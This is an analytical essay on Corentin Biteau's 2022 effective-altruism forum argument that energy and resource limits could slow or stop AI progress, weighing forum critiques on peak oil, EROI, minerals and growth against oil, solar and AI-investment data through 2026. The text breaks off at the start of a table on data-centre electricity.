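# Corentin Biteau's claim that energy and resource limits could slow or stop AI progress

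## What Biteau claimed about energy and AI

In August 2022 Corentin Biteau argued that the world will probably have less and less energy in the coming decades, and that the economic damage could delay or prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He made the case on the online forum of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. Biteau thought AI used little energy, and expected the energy decline to affect it mainly through investors and chip factories, whereas public debate about AI and energy mostly concerns the electricity that data centres consume.

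Biteau was a developer in the French EA community with no background in energy. He had spent more than a year reading energy specialists, including the engineer Jean-Marc Jancovici and the economist Gaël Giraud, and he presented his work as a compilation of specialists' views, with no original calculations.

The series consists of a summary, Biteau's *The great energy descent (short version)* (2022), and three longer parts on energy supply, the economic consequences and what to do about them. Biteau posted it on 31 August, one day before the deadline of the EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest ("red teaming" means attacking your own side's ideas to find the weak points). In *Announcing a contest*, Lizka, finm and jtm (2022) said they planned to award $100,000 for critical work on the theory and practice of effective altruism. Biteau's summary was one of 31 entries, out of 341, to win a prize,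 and was later named the most underrated forum post of 2022, though neither award shows that its claims about geology are correct.

Biteau criticised an assumption he found throughout EA, that past growth will continue and humanity's future will be a larger industrial civilisation much like today's. The assumption matters most to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists often count on people settling other planets, and they worry a good deal about AGI. Biteau reasoned that if energy runs short, they will need to revise both expectations.

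### From peak oil to broken supply chains

Biteau's argument begins with peak oil, the point at which world oil production reaches its maximum and starts to fall, with much oil still in the ground. Companies drill the easy fields first, so the remaining oil takes more money and energy to extract. Biteau expected the decline to start before 2040 and thought output might never again reach its November 2018 level. He noted that Russia had announced a peak in 2019, that Saudi Arabia expected one in 2027, and that many American oil executives believed US output had already peaked. He expected gas and coal to last a little longer.

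Biteau accepted that solar panels, batteries and reactors work, but doubted that they could be built at the scale needed to replace fossil fuels. Manufacturers burn oil, coal and gas at every stage of production, and move the parts by diesel truck and ship. A mine takes 7 to 15 years to go from exploration to production, a nuclear plant takes 10 to 15 years to build, and past energy transitions took 50 to 70 years. Between 2009 and 2019, renewables grew by almost 5% a year and fossil fuels by 1.7%, but fossil fuel use rose far more in absolute terms because it started from a much larger base. He concluded that the most likely future was an energy descent, a long decline in the energy available to society, beginning within decades.

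Dave Denkenberger, a co-founder of ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster, reviewed Biteau's drafts. He argued roughly that scarcity raises prices and that high prices pay for substitutes. Once somebody sells a working substitute, he thought, the incentive to scale it up will be enormous. Biteau answered that prices cannot rise far enough. By his rule of thumb, a recession followed whenever energy costs reached about 8–10% of GDP in the past 50 years. Customers then stop buying and the price drops, which scares off investors who might have financed a smelter with a 30-year payback. Biteau called this one of the most underrated limits on the transition.

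Biteau argued that with less energy, the economy would stop growing and then contract, because he thought output closely follows energy use. After criticism, he allowed that the two probably influence each other. For the step from contraction to collapse, he relied on a study by analysts of the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, that had leaked some years earlier.

The German analysts pictured economies as moving within a narrow band of stability. Inside the band, an oil shortage does harm in proportion to its size: transport and food cost more, households buy less, and governments must choose between feeding people, supporting the unemployed and investing in substitutes. Outside it, the damage causes further damage. An economy leaves the band when firms and savers conclude that it will go on shrinking with no end in sight. Most companies can then no longer count on a profit, so nobody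 has a reason to invest savings in them, and they cannot pay interest or dividends. Banks and stock exchanges could fail. After that, the analysts foresaw worthless currencies, broken international production chains, state bankruptcies and finally famine. They pointed out that West German unemployment rose fourfold in the oil crisis of the mid-1970s, even though everyone knew at the time that the crisis would pass.

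Biteau was careful to present the study as a worst case that need not come true. The analysts also assumed that no other fuel could make up for the lost oil in the foreseeable future, which is the point Denkenberger disputed. Their scenario therefore shows how a collapse could unfold if Biteau is right about energy, but it gives no reason to think that he is.

Biteau used a report by the Risk/Resilience network to explain how bank failures could idle factories. Long supply chains run on credit and on trust in money, so a financial crisis can stop parts from moving even where the factories are intact. Wind turbines and solar farms need some of those parts to keep running. Lenders who doubt that their customers will stay solvent would also refuse to finance a nuclear plant or an Arctic oilfield, which would speed up the energy descent. Biteau added that no country, except perhaps China, has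 everything it needs to make a computer.

Biteau labelled all of this speculative. He thought governments might confine the damage to the financial sector, or put their countries on a war footing and direct investment themselves.

### What this would do to AI

Biteau discussed AI in two paragraphs near the end of the part on economic consequences. He began by admitting that prediction is harder here and that he needed more input from experts. Because AI accounted for a very small fraction of energy use, he did not expect scarcity to directly deprive it of energy. But he thought AI depended on a stable social and financial environment and on long supply chains, which break down in his scenario.

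Biteau argued that companies under pressure would put less money into AI. AI was advancing fast, he wrote, because interest was strong and hopes were high. People dealing with energy shortages, food prices, debt and unrest would lose some of that interest. Many firms would cut whatever brought no immediate return, and if customers spent less on inessentials, the firms paying for AI research would have less to spend.

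He gave more weight to hardware. He argued that severe financial crises could slow the exponential growth of computing, and that depleted resources could make components more expensive and their supply less reliable. He cited microchips as an example of a fragile product, because a one-minute blackout can interrupt a manufacturing process that has taken weeks.

Biteau's argument depends on how soon AGI would arrive. If it was likely to appear within ten years of August 2022 (by about 2032), he thought the energy descent "shouldn't change a lot". If it took longer, he thought the crises would have time to affect AI development, making AGI less likely. The short version goes a little further and describes scenarios in which the consequences of the descent prevent AI's development.

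Readers soon questioned how this would happen. On 2 September a commenter named Robin, whose work was related to models that project long-term energy use, wrote that a stagnant energy supply would limit AI, though perhaps only weakly, because the energy needed for a given amount of computing had halved every few years. In a comment under *The great energy descent (short version)*, Biteau agreed that AI uses little energy but said that a breakdown in the capacity to invest might prevent it. Two days later, the commenter Wei Dai having asked why an abundant energy system could not use common minerals alone, Biteau replied that a smartphone contains some 60 metals, and he doubted that a society limited to the abundant ones could make computers except on a much smaller scale. Another commenter objected that silicon is plentiful and that chips need only minute quantities of other elements. That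 seems a fair answer about basic computing, but it doesn't address supply chains, since trade can fail for lack of credit even when raw materials are plentiful.

The blackout example is weaker than it looks. Robin pointed out that a sector that cannot tolerate power cuts can have its own generators or storage, and chip factories are a clear example of such a sector. Power cuts would hold back computing for years only if they were frequent and the backup also failed.

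The larger difficulty is how long a disruption would last. Robin knew of few supply disruptions, apart from those caused by sanctions, that had lasted much more than a year, because so many people stand to make money by ending them. Biteau answered that even a short breakdown could do terrible damage, and cited North Korea, where the loss of Soviet oil helped cause a famine that killed hundreds of thousands. This is a persuasive reason to store food, but it establishes less about AI, because a field that loses its funding and chips for two years can pick up again afterwards. A deep crisis is enough to delay AGI, but preventing it would take a contraction that was permanent or lasted until the skills and factories disappeared, which would require the most extreme version of Biteau's scenario.

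He also assumed that struggling companies would cut AI research early. A struggling government might instead protect AI to support its military or productivity. Biteau expected some states to take over investment in a crisis, but he was referring to energy projects and did not consider whether they might also invest in AI.

### Why a setback might be good news

Because Biteau shared effective altruism's concern with human extinction, he looked for benefits in the economic disaster he forecast. In the last part of *The great energy descent*, he cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a roughly one in six chance that humanity ends in catastrophe if things go on as they are. He listed "rogue AIs" among the causes, along with nuclear war, gene editing and environmental ruin. People need a great deal of energy to bring about such disasters. He also adopted the writer Richard Heinberg's idea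 that humanity is overpowered, so strong that it may wipe itself out by accident. More energy would mean more years in which to build dangerous AI. He therefore advised effective altruists to put only limited effort into finding new energy sources, and was unsure that people should do everything possible to prevent the decline.

Biteau rejected the premise of a standard longtermist objection, that a civilisation spreading through the galaxy could contain so many lives that giving up the chance of it would be an immense loss, worth considerable risk to avoid. He put the probability that people never colonise another solar system at 99%. Someone who thinks space settlement even modestly likely will weigh that loss against the risk differently.

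Biteau's own account of the descent includes wars over oil, authoritarian governments and states that turn inward, none of which would make nuclear war less likely or people more careful with dangerous technology. He raised the possibility that slower AI would be good news, but did not estimate how far these dangers would offset the gain.

### The probabilities, and the one that is missing

Biteau attached numbers to many of his claims, while warning that he had little practice at it.

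| Claim | Biteau's probability |
|---|---|
| World oil production peaks before 2030 | 70% |
| World oil production peaks before 2040 | 95% |
| An energy descent occurs in the next decades | over 85% |
| Total energy production declines before 2050 | 90% |
| A long-term energy descent, if it comes, causes a long-term recession | 95% |
| A great energy-induced financial crisis occurs within 10 years | 70% |
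| A great energy-induced financial crisis occurs within 30 years | 95% |
| All societies suffer a sudden and brutal collapse this century | 20% |

The figure for collapse came from Nate Hagens, an American writer on energy whom Biteau admired. Hagens expects societies to adapt and reorganise more often than they collapse. Together, the figures for the descent and for the recession that follows it imply a chance of just over 80% that the world enters a long recession for lack of energy. That forecast is very confident, given that Biteau described the subject as full of unknowns.

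The table has no row for AI. In the short version and the part on economic consequences, Biteau doesn't estimate how likely the descent is to delay AGI or by how many years, and doesn't examine any named forecast of when AGI might arrive. "Less likely" could mean a fall from 90% to 85% or from 90% to 10%.

Biteau's numbers are also hard to reconcile with the ten-year condition. He gave a great financial crisis a 70% chance of striking by 2032, so AI could lose its funding within the period in which he expected little to change. He may have expected the crisis to come late in the decade, or AI companies to survive it, but he did not say. In the same passage, he also gave a second version of the condition, in which AGI becomes less likely if it has not appeared before the descent begins. By his own figures, total energy production might hold up until the 2040s, which would give AI developers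 much longer than ten years.

The claim therefore depends on comparing the dates of the energy descent with those of AI progress, which Biteau left to others. He proposed that EA's forecasters hold a tournament on energy indicators and estimate the probability of the descent once someone had defined it precisely. AI forecasts were already appearing on the same forum, and their dates were changing. In December 2022, *The next decades might be wild* (mariushobbhahn, 2022) described how the world might change as AI advanced. By April 2023, mariushobbhahn expected many of the developments it had placed in 2030–2040 to happen before 2030.

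## Theory and models: must energy supply and growth fall?

Biteau's forecast assumes that as fuels and ores become harder to extract, society will have less energy to use, and that an economy with less energy must shrink. Readers disputed both assumptions at length in the comments on *The great energy descent (short version)* from September 2022 to July 2023, and Biteau conceded several points.

### The energy cost of energy

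Energy return on investment (EROI) is the energy a source delivers divided by the energy spent to obtain it. If a company spends one barrel's worth of energy to bring up twenty barrels of oil, that oil has an EROI of 20. If all producers together obtain energy E, they spend E/EROI to get it, which leaves E − E/EROI for the rest of society. The share left is therefore 1 − 1/EROI.

| EROI | Share left for society | Output needed to deliver one unit |
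|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 1.05 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.11 |
| 5 | 80% | 1.25 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.00 |

A fall in EROI from 20 to 10 reduces the share of energy left for society by five percentage points, while a fall from 5 to 2 reduces it by thirty. Biteau put the EROI of Ghawar, the giant Saudi oilfield, at 50 and that of American shale oil at between 5 and 10. He also cited an estimate that oil extraction already consumed energy equal to 15% of what it produced and would consume about half by 2050, which corresponds to a fall in EROI from roughly 7 to 2.

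Biteau inferred that a complex society needs an EROI of about 10 to 12. He wrote that most past societies, including hunter-gatherers, had an EROI above 10 and used the surplus to support children, old people, officials and armies. He cited a calculation that transport alone requires an EROI of at least 3, counting the energy that goes into roads and trucks. He doubted that renewables could reach a high enough EROI, since they would also need energy for storage and for processing poorer ores.

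Robin, the commenter who worked with long-term energy models, replied that any such minimum depends on where you draw the boundary. Suppose a solar panel has an EROI of 10 and its owner uses all the output to make more panels. The second generation returns 100 units for the one unit spent at the start, even though the panels are no better. This is a good reason to distrust a threshold taken from farming societies or oil wells, but it doesn't make low returns harmless. Over both generations the owner has spent 11 units to get 110, so the ratio is still 10. Robin agreed that a society running on panels with an EROI of 1.1 would have practical problems. By the formula, it would have to produce 11 units for every one left for other uses.

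A more damaging objection came from a commenter called timunderwood. Biteau had written that with an EROI of 2, about half of society's resources, and perhaps half its workers, would go into producing energy. On 11 October 2022 timunderwood answered that EROI tells you how much equipment you need and nothing about what the equipment costs:

cost of the energy system = (total energy produced ÷ energy produced per unit of equipment) × cost per unit of equipment

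An EROI of 2 doubles the total energy that producers must generate, and whether that matters depends on the price. The world uses around 150 million gigawatt-hours a year, so at an EROI of 2 it would have to produce 300 million. On timunderwood's assumptions about sunshine, that takes about 150,000 gigawatts of solar panels. At $1 per watt, the panels would cost $150 trillion. If they last 20 years, replacing them would cost $7.5 trillion a year, which is less than 10% of world GDP. With the same EROI but a price of $5 per watt, the annual cost would be about a third of GDP, and at $100 per watt no society could pay it.

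This calculation is rough. It leaves out storage, power lines and interest, and borrowing the $150 trillion at 5% would raise the yearly payment to about $12 trillion. It also overstates the energy needed, because the 150 million gigawatt-hours include fuel that engines and power stations turn into waste heat, much of which an electric system wouldn't have to replace. These corrections don't support the claim that an EROI of 2 must take half of everything.

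Biteau withdrew the claim the next day. He said he didn't know the true percentage and removed it from his longer document, though he still thought it risky to assume that a complex society could manage on a low EROI.

A month later another reader, vincentzh, defended the original claim with an argument from biophysical economics, a school that treats economic value as embodied energy. *The great energy descent (short version)* has the derivation in its comments. Suppose equipment costs α dollars for each unit of energy spent on making it. The energy system then costs αE/EROI. Suppose also that the whole economy yields β dollars of GDP for each unit of energy it uses, so that GDP is βE. Energy's share of GDP is then

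(α/β) × 1/EROI

and if α and β are about equal, an EROI of 2 does take half of GDP.

The algebra is correct, so the conclusion depends on whether α and β are about equal. In timunderwood's example they are far apart. Panels costing $7.5 trillion a year embody 150 million gigawatt-hours, which makes α about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. If world GDP is about $100 trillion and the economy produces 300 million gigawatt-hours, β is about 33 cents. The ratio is 0.15, and energy's share is 7.5%. The biophysical school has to show that solar panels cannot be that cheap for the energy they embody, which does not follow from its definition of value.

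Biteau's own figures also count against treating 1/EROI and energy's share of GDP as interchangeable. He noticed that worldwide EROI was between 10 and 20 and that energy cost about 6.5% of world GDP in 2021, which fits 1/EROI quite well. But he put the cost for 2022 at about 13%. The physical return on the world's wells, mines and panels cannot have halved in a year, so the share doubled because prices rose.

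### Ores, batteries and common rock

Biteau argues that shortages of energy and minerals can reinforce each other. Miners dig the rich ores first, so each tonne of metal takes more energy than the last. If energy becomes scarce, they produce less metal, and manufacturers can then build fewer of the panels, turbines and batteries that might relieve the scarcity.

Biteau took his numbers from a report that Simon Michaux wrote for the Geological Survey of Finland (GTK). Michaux calculated that replacing fossil fuels would take 221,594 new power plants, when the world had 46,423 in 2018. The number of plants is a poor guide to the amount of material needed, because by Michaux's own count it takes 213 average solar farms to replace one average coal plant. Michaux concluded that the world had neither the time nor the resources to replace fossil fuels within a few decades.

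Critics focused on storage. Michaux assumed that a renewable grid would need weeks of storage to get through the winter and that batteries would supply it, which greatly increases the demand for metals. Biteau cited a European study that found a month of storage necessary even with a grid reaching across the Mediterranean, and another author who thought up to seven weeks might be needed. But grid operators have cheaper ways to get through the winter than a month of batteries. Denkenberger pointed out that wind peaks in winter and solar in summer, that companies can build more capacity than they need, and that old coal plants can burn crop and logging residues. Wei Dai suggested using batteries only for day-to-day storage and keeping some fossil fuel plants for the rest.

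A later critic added pumped hydro, which stores energy by pumping water uphill and releasing it through turbines when power is needed. The critic complained that Michaux had dismissed it for lack of sites based on a study of Singapore, which is flat. The same critic divided the 89 million tonnes of lithium that geologists had identified by 6 kg per electric car and got more than 14 billion cars, about ten times the number on the road. Biteau replied that these objections reduced his confidence in Michaux's work. The objections don't remove the problem of time, since mines must be opened before factories can use the lithium.

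Denkenberger also disputed the loop itself. Peak-oil writers use the Hubbert curve, in which production rises, peaks and declines. He thought it suited fossil fuels but not minerals, because aluminium, iron and silicon are so common that companies could mine them from ordinary rock. He added that turbines, solar cells and heat storage can be made from common minerals. If so, the energy system can keep running without rare metals and can power the extraction of rare metals for other industries. Biteau answered that ordinary rock contains only a fifth as much aluminium as ore does, so mining it takes more energy, and that nobody can build an infinite number of solar panels.

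By January 2023, Robin was arguing that studies showing clean energy will need four times as much of some mineral sound more dramatic than they are, because they usually count only the mineral's use in energy technology, which starts from a small base. Of the minerals whose demand was set to exceed current production by 2050, Robin thought only lithium would be hard to replace. The International Energy Agency saw no shortage of resources, though it warned that declining ore quality would raise costs. Whether minerals limit growth therefore depends on energy supply. Declining ore grades would worsen an energy shortage, but they are poor evidence that one will occur.

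Biteau had written that China controlled about 80% of the raw materials chain. Denkenberger checked the reference, found no evidence for the figure, and guessed that the share was about half. Biteau agreed that 80% was a stretch but said, reasonably, that even half would leave other countries exposed if China cut its exports.

### Does the economy shrink when energy does?

Biteau relied mainly on a 2014 paper by Giraud and Kahraman for the link between energy and growth. They found that output depended more strongly on energy than on labour or capital. Most economists would expect a much weaker effect. In standard theory, an input's effect on output is roughly proportional to its share of costs, so if energy costs 8% of GDP, using 1% less of it lowers output by about 0.08%.

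Robin noticed that nobody had peer-reviewed the paper, and that its data ended before renewables supplied a notable share of the world's energy. Biteau admitted that he had missed the lack of review, and this criticism led him to allow for influence in both directions, with growth paying for investment in energy and energy shortages holding back growth. He was not sure this changed his conclusions much. This two-way influence should weaken them somewhat, because if people use more energy when they get richer, part of the historical correlation is not evidence of what happens when supply falls.

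Biteau had also cited a 99% correlation between energy use and GDP from year to year, but timunderwood thought this meant little. In a recession people cut back on whatever they can do without, so sales of clothes or fast food might follow GDP nearly as closely. Biteau replied that energy differs from ordinary purchases because every factory and lorry runs on it. He pointed to economists such as Ayres and Warr, who found that energy, once included as an input, could explain growth usually credited to technology. This is a serious argument for energy's importance, but it doesn't show how much energy a dollar of output will need in thirty years.

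Decoupling means output grows faster than energy use (relative decoupling) or grows while energy use falls (absolute decoupling). Robin said that worldwide energy use per person had risen by about 12% over four decades, while GDP per person had more than doubled. Biteau accepted this as relative decoupling but thought the world would need absolute decoupling, which he had seen only in some rich countries. He suspected that even those cases reflected factories moving abroad.

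Growth in GDP is roughly the growth in energy use plus the growth in output per unit of energy. Robin's figures imply that output per unit of energy rose by at least 1.4% a year. If that continued, energy use per person could fall by 1% a year and GDP per person would still rise slowly, but a fall of 3% a year would make people poorer. Biteau had reason to doubt that the improvement would continue, because he believed that efficiency gains were slowing and must eventually reach physical limits. Denkenberger thought the issue was irrelevant. Sunlight supplies vastly more energy than people use, so in his view the world did not need to grow while using less energy.

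Biteau also uses the rule that a recession follows when energy costs reach 8–10% of GDP. In a 2016 paper, Fizaine and Court found a similar limit for the United States, whose economy could not grow when energy costs exceeded 11% of GDP. Yet by Biteau's estimate, energy costs reached 13% of world GDP in 2022, and the world economy still grew that year and the next. The rule therefore failed a clear test, although one year cannot refute a rule of thumb, especially one based largely on American data.

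The rule also supports a weaker conclusion than Biteau needs. According to timunderwood, a jump in energy prices causes a recession because households suddenly have less to spend on everything else. If prices then stay high, the loss has already happened, and growth can resume from the lower level. American health care takes a far larger share of GDP than it did in the 1980s, and the rest of the economy has still grown.

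### A slow squeeze or a sudden one

In September 2022 Denkenberger made the calculation that most directly challenges Biteau's forecast of a long recession. He supposed that energy's share of the economy doubles from 8% to 16% over 30 years. The share left for everything else would fall from 92% to 84%, slowing growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. With underlying growth of 2% a year, the economy would be about 66% larger after 30 years instead of 81%. He thought energy prices would have to rise tenfold or more to cancel growth altogether over several decades.

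Biteau asked whether Denkenberger had data for this, and argued that energy's effect is multiplied because its price is part of the price of everything trucks carry. Denkenberger didn't think the effect would last once the economy had adjusted, but he wanted an economist's opinion. If the 8% already includes what hauliers and factories pay for fuel, as such totals normally do, adding their higher prices counts the same cost twice.

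Biteau's better example was Germany, which got about 10% of its energy from Russian gas. By the cost-share reasoning, losing that gas would reduce GDP by only 0.5–0.8%. He asked Denkenberger to imagine telling the German government that losing the gas was no big deal. Denkenberger replied that the speed of the change is what matters. He agreed that if spending on energy rose from 8% to 10% of GDP in a single year, the loss would far outweigh a year's growth, but he said depletion is much more gradual than that.

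This is their main disagreement, and the oil shocks give some support to each side. Biteau noted that jumps in the oil price came before or during 10 of the 12 American recessions since the Second World War. After the shocks of the 1970s, power companies replaced oil with coal and gas, and oil companies developed Alaska and the North Sea. Eventually the world produced more oil than before. Denkenberger expects scarcity to work this way. But Biteau observed that growth never returned to the pace of the 1950s and 1960s, and that these substitutes were mostly worse than the cheap oil they replaced.

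Biteau regarded the financial crisis of 2008 as possibly a third oil shock. Oil had gone from $20 a barrel in 2002 to $140 in 2008, although world production had merely stopped growing fast enough to meet demand. Denkenberger calculated that even an oil shortfall of 2% a year amounts to only 0.8% of all energy, but Biteau thought 2008 showed that a small shortfall could be enough to cause a crisis. Reckless mortgage lending also helped to cause that crisis, so the effect of oil is hard to isolate. Still, the example shows that a gradual change in the quantity of oil can produce a sharp change in its price, a possibility that Denkenberger's smooth 30-year path leaves out.

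The damage such jumps do in future will depend on how much of the economy still runs on fossil fuels. Electricity is changing quickly, and renewables generated more of the world's power than coal in 2025, according to the London School of Economics' *Has the clean energy transition stalled* (2026). But electricity made up only about a fifth of final energy use when Biteau wrote, and he worried more about trucks, steel and cement. Smelters last 20 to 50 years, which slows their replacement. When Robin told him that Volvo was already selling electric trucks, Biteau became more optimistic about them, but he still expected replacing most of the world's diesel fleet to take 20 or 30 years.

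### Models with and without limits

Biteau relied on MEDEAS for modelling. It is an integrated assessment model, a type of computer model that combines the economy, energy and climate to project long-term scenarios. He chose it because it included factors he thought other models ignored: limited fuel supplies, falling EROI, the materials and energy needed to build a new system, and heavy damage from climate change.

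The modellers ran four versions, with energy limits, climate damage, both or neither. With both, which is the main run, energy use and GDP per person level off and then decline. They also decline with either one alone, and keep rising only with neither, which Biteau considered the assumption behind most other models. He concluded that limits change everything. Because climate damage alone brings GDP down even with unlimited energy, the decline in the main run is not specifically a finding about energy. The results also depend heavily on how severe the modellers made the damage. Denkenberger thought they had made it too severe and had been too pessimistic about efficiency and the growth of renewables.

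Robin objected to the economics in MEDEAS. As Robin understood it, the model fixes demand in advance and records a shortage when supply falls below it, whereas in a market higher prices would lead people to use less. The model also doesn't allow recycling rates to rise. Robin concluded that MEDEAS supports the view that scarcity would lower GDP, but doesn't show by how much. Biteau called these important limitations.

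Biteau criticised the standard models, including those behind the scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. He said they leave out limits on fossil fuels and minerals, let one resource substitute perfectly for another, take GDP as given and assume efficiency gains far beyond anything on record. Robin replied that good models do not take GDP as given, and do include the land biofuels need and the energy lost in making hydrogen. Modellers omit individual minerals, Robin said, because technology changes too fast. Concern about cobalt, for example, was already dated because manufacturers were learning to make batteries without it. In January 2023 Robin granted that the models simplify a great deal, but said Biteau had not shown that any missing factor would seriously change the results.

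That seems right as far as it goes, since it is easier to list what a model of the world leaves out than to know which omissions matter. But the optimists face the same difficulty. Many of the scenarios Robin cited were built to meet a climate target, so they describe how a transition could succeed if governments and investors did what the modellers assume. Denkenberger is confident that people will avoid an energy descent, but these scenarios are only evidence that they could.

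### Where Biteau ended up

In his last long reply in the thread, dated 29 July 2023, Biteau said he had become more optimistic about renewables, which were improving faster than almost anyone had expected, so that papers went out of date within a few years. He also said he had underestimated people's ability to adapt in several respects. He now called the EROI of renewables "correct", by which he seems to have meant good enough, and he gave a higher probability to a transition in which energy use keeps growing. He did not say how much higher, or revise the figure of over 85% he had given for a descent.

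He had also become more worried about the near future. He was thinking less about 2050 and more about the years when fossil fuel supplies would tighten while most trucks, steelworks and fertiliser plants still depended on them. He thought batteries were a long way from storing enough energy to cover seasonal shortfalls.

This position is more defensible than his original one. It also makes his case that limits could delay AGI stronger than his case that they could prevent it, because prevention would require a lasting decline, which he had become less sure of.

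## The record since 2022: oil, solar power and the AI build-out

Biteau made several statements in August 2022 that can now be checked against official figures. The most precise is in *The great energy descent (short version)*, where he thought it possible that world oil production would never return to its November 2018 level.

### Oil output since 2018

Production later passed that level. World output in November 2018 was 84.2 million barrels a day, according to the first official figures, listed in *EIA's Data for World and Non-OPEC Oil Production*. It reached a record 86.7 million in February 2026, according to *Record High February World Oil Production* (Ovi, 2026), a blog post based on data from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). Allowing for later revisions to the 2018 figure, the gain was a little over 2 million barrels a day.

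These figures cover crude oil and condensate, a very light oil that comes up with natural gas. Headline totals are larger because they also include biofuels and gases such as propane and butane (Taipei Times, 2025). On that wider count, supply reached a record 109 million barrels a day in September 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Oil Market Report* (2025). The narrower count is fairer to Biteau. Crude output rose by about 2.5% in just over seven years, while the world's population grew by about 7%, so there was less crude per person than in 2018. Biteau was wrong about the level of output, but he had good reason to think that the easy growth was over.

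American oil output had not peaked, although many US oil executives had told Biteau's sources that it had. It averaged 13.6 million barrels a day in 2025, more than any country had ever produced, according to the EIA's *The United States produced more crude oil than any other country* (2026). In November 2018 it had been 11.9 million. Companies produced this much even though the American oil price fell from $77 a barrel in 2024 to $65 in 2025, because they were getting more oil from each shale well.

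Russia fits Biteau's account better. It produced 9.9 million barrels a day in 2025, down from almost 11 million in November 2018, and has not exceeded the peak it announced for 2019. But the EIA blamed the recent lack of growth on voluntary cuts and the war with Ukraine, so Russia's output is poor evidence of geological limits. Saudi Arabia raised output from 9.2 to 9.6 million barrels a day in 2025 because the exporters' group OPEC+ relaxed its production limits. It is too early to test Biteau's expectation that Saudi output would peak in 2027.

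Some peak-oil writers have conceded that crude oil production did not peak in 2018. In *Peak crude oil did not happen in 2018* (Friedemann, 2026), Alice Friedemann wrote that experts had explained to her that companies started new projects after oil rose to $100 a barrel in 2022. Denkenberger had argued that scarcity would work this way, although he was thinking mainly of substitutes for oil.

Oil fields are still depleting despite record output. DW reported an IEA warning that production from existing fields would fall by about 8% a year without steady investment. At the February 2026 level, that would be a loss of nearly 7 million barrels a day in the first year, or about two-thirds of Russia's output. Friedemann added that companies found an average of 5.7 billion barrels a year between 2012 and 2024, when they needed about 10 billion to offset the decline. They can draw for some time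 on oil they have found but not yet developed. Biteau's 70% probability of a peak before 2030 therefore looks high, but it is too early to call it wrong.

### Solar power grew, and so did fossil fuels

Biteau had expected the alternatives to scale up slowly. But solar generation grew by about 30% in 2025 and reached 8.7% of the world's electricity, almost as much as nuclear power, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). The increase of 600 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours each) was the largest ever in one year for any source of electricity, excluding recoveries from crises, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). Companies also added almost 110 gigawatts of battery storage, about 40% more than the year before, and roughly one new car in four was electric.

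Yet in 2025 the world burned more fossil fuel than ever. Total energy supply passed 600 exajoules for the first time, and fossil fuels provided 86% of it. Oil, gas and coal together added 6.0 exajoules and renewables added 3.3, according to DieselNet's *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Solar power made up only 1.7% of total supply. The IEA, which counts differently, attributes nearly 60% of the growth in demand to low-emission sources, but it also found that use of all three fossil fuels rose.

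Less work remains than the 86% figure implies, because engines and power stations waste roughly two-thirds of the energy in fossil fuels (Carbon Brief, *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source of new*, 2026). Renewables have begun to replace fossil fuels in power generation, where fossil-fuelled output fell in 2025 even as electricity demand set a record (Creamer, *Fossil generation ‘substituted’ by renewables in 2025 amid electricity tipping point*, 2026). Elsewhere, clean energy has mostly been used in addition to fossil fuels rather than in place of them. There was no sign of an energy descent by the end of 2025, but if oil had started to decline that year, most of the world's trucks and ships would still have needed it.

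### Two energy shocks

Europe was already in an energy crisis when Biteau published. Russia had invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and was cutting off most of the gas it sent to Europe by pipeline. The war also stopped production at two Ukrainian companies that made about half of the world's purified neon, which chip factories use in their lasers. The factories relied on stockpiles and other suppliers, and worldwide chip sales still set a record that year.

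Private investment in AI fell by about a quarter in 2022, according to Stanford University's AI Index, while central banks raised interest rates to fight inflation that expensive energy had helped cause. This resembles the funding mechanism Biteau described, though investors were also correcting the very high valuations they had given technology companies during the pandemic. The fall was brief. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2025 the largest technology companies' capital investment exceeded $400 billion a year, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

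The war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, cut oil supply far more. It closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Gulf producers ship most of their oil and gas. From March to September, world oil supply averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, according to IEA figures in Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). That is about 7.5% of supply, nearly four times the yearly shortfall of 2% that Denkenberger and Biteau argued over.

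The world coped mainly by using less oil. Consumption was 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier in the second quarter and 3.8 million lower in the third, a total reduction of about 800 million barrels. Stocks also fell by 462 million barrels between the start of the war and the end of October, according to Cui's report for Xinhua's Chinese service, *国际能源署预计第四季度全球石油供应转向过剩* (2026). By October, supply had recovered to 105.4 million barrels a day. The IEA expected a surplus in the last quarter of the year, even though attacks on shipping continued, according to BNN Bloomberg's *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026). Diesel, the fuel Biteau worried about most, recovered more slowly, and governments were still releasing emergency stocks of it.

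Friedemann thinks world oil output will probably never return to its pre-war level, because wells that producers shut during the war may have lost pressure. The IEA instead projects that supply will average 108.1 million barrels a day in 2027, which by its own figures is about 1.8 million more than in 2025. The quick recovery in October supports the IEA's forecast, though supply was still 2.9 million barrels a day below the previous year.

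AI companies did not cut back. In April 2026, with the strait closed, the IEA expected the largest technology companies to increase their capital spending by another 75% that year, to about $700 billion. The war threatened their supply of chips as well as their energy. Qatar produces about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use to cool silicon wafers, and exports it through the strait. At the end of the year, AI developers were still competing for every advanced chip they could get.

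Biteau expected companies under pressure to cut AI early, but in 2026 they did not. His funding argument has still become stronger in one respect, because a deep recession could now hit AI harder than it would have in 2022. Five technology companies now invest more than the world invests in oil and gas production, and the IEA warned that data centres had become too expensive for companies to pay for from their own resources. Companies have to borrow or raise money from investors, so the pace of building now depends on market sentiment and the wider economy.

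Neither shock resembled a decline lasting decades. The oil under the Gulf was still there, so lenders and shipowners could plan for its return, and stored oil could cover part of the shortfall until then. In a long decline, the stored oil would run out and supply would not recover. The Bundeswehr analysts expected the financial system to fail under those conditions. The two crises are good evidence that AI can withstand a sudden loss of fuel lasting several months, but they provide very little evidence of how investors would behave if they expected less energy every year.

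### Electricity for data centres

Biteau did not expect AI to run short of energy directly, and the worldwide totals support him. Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to the IEA. In a separate overview, the IEA put their share of world electricity demand at 1.5%.

| Electricity in 2025 | TWh |
|---|---|
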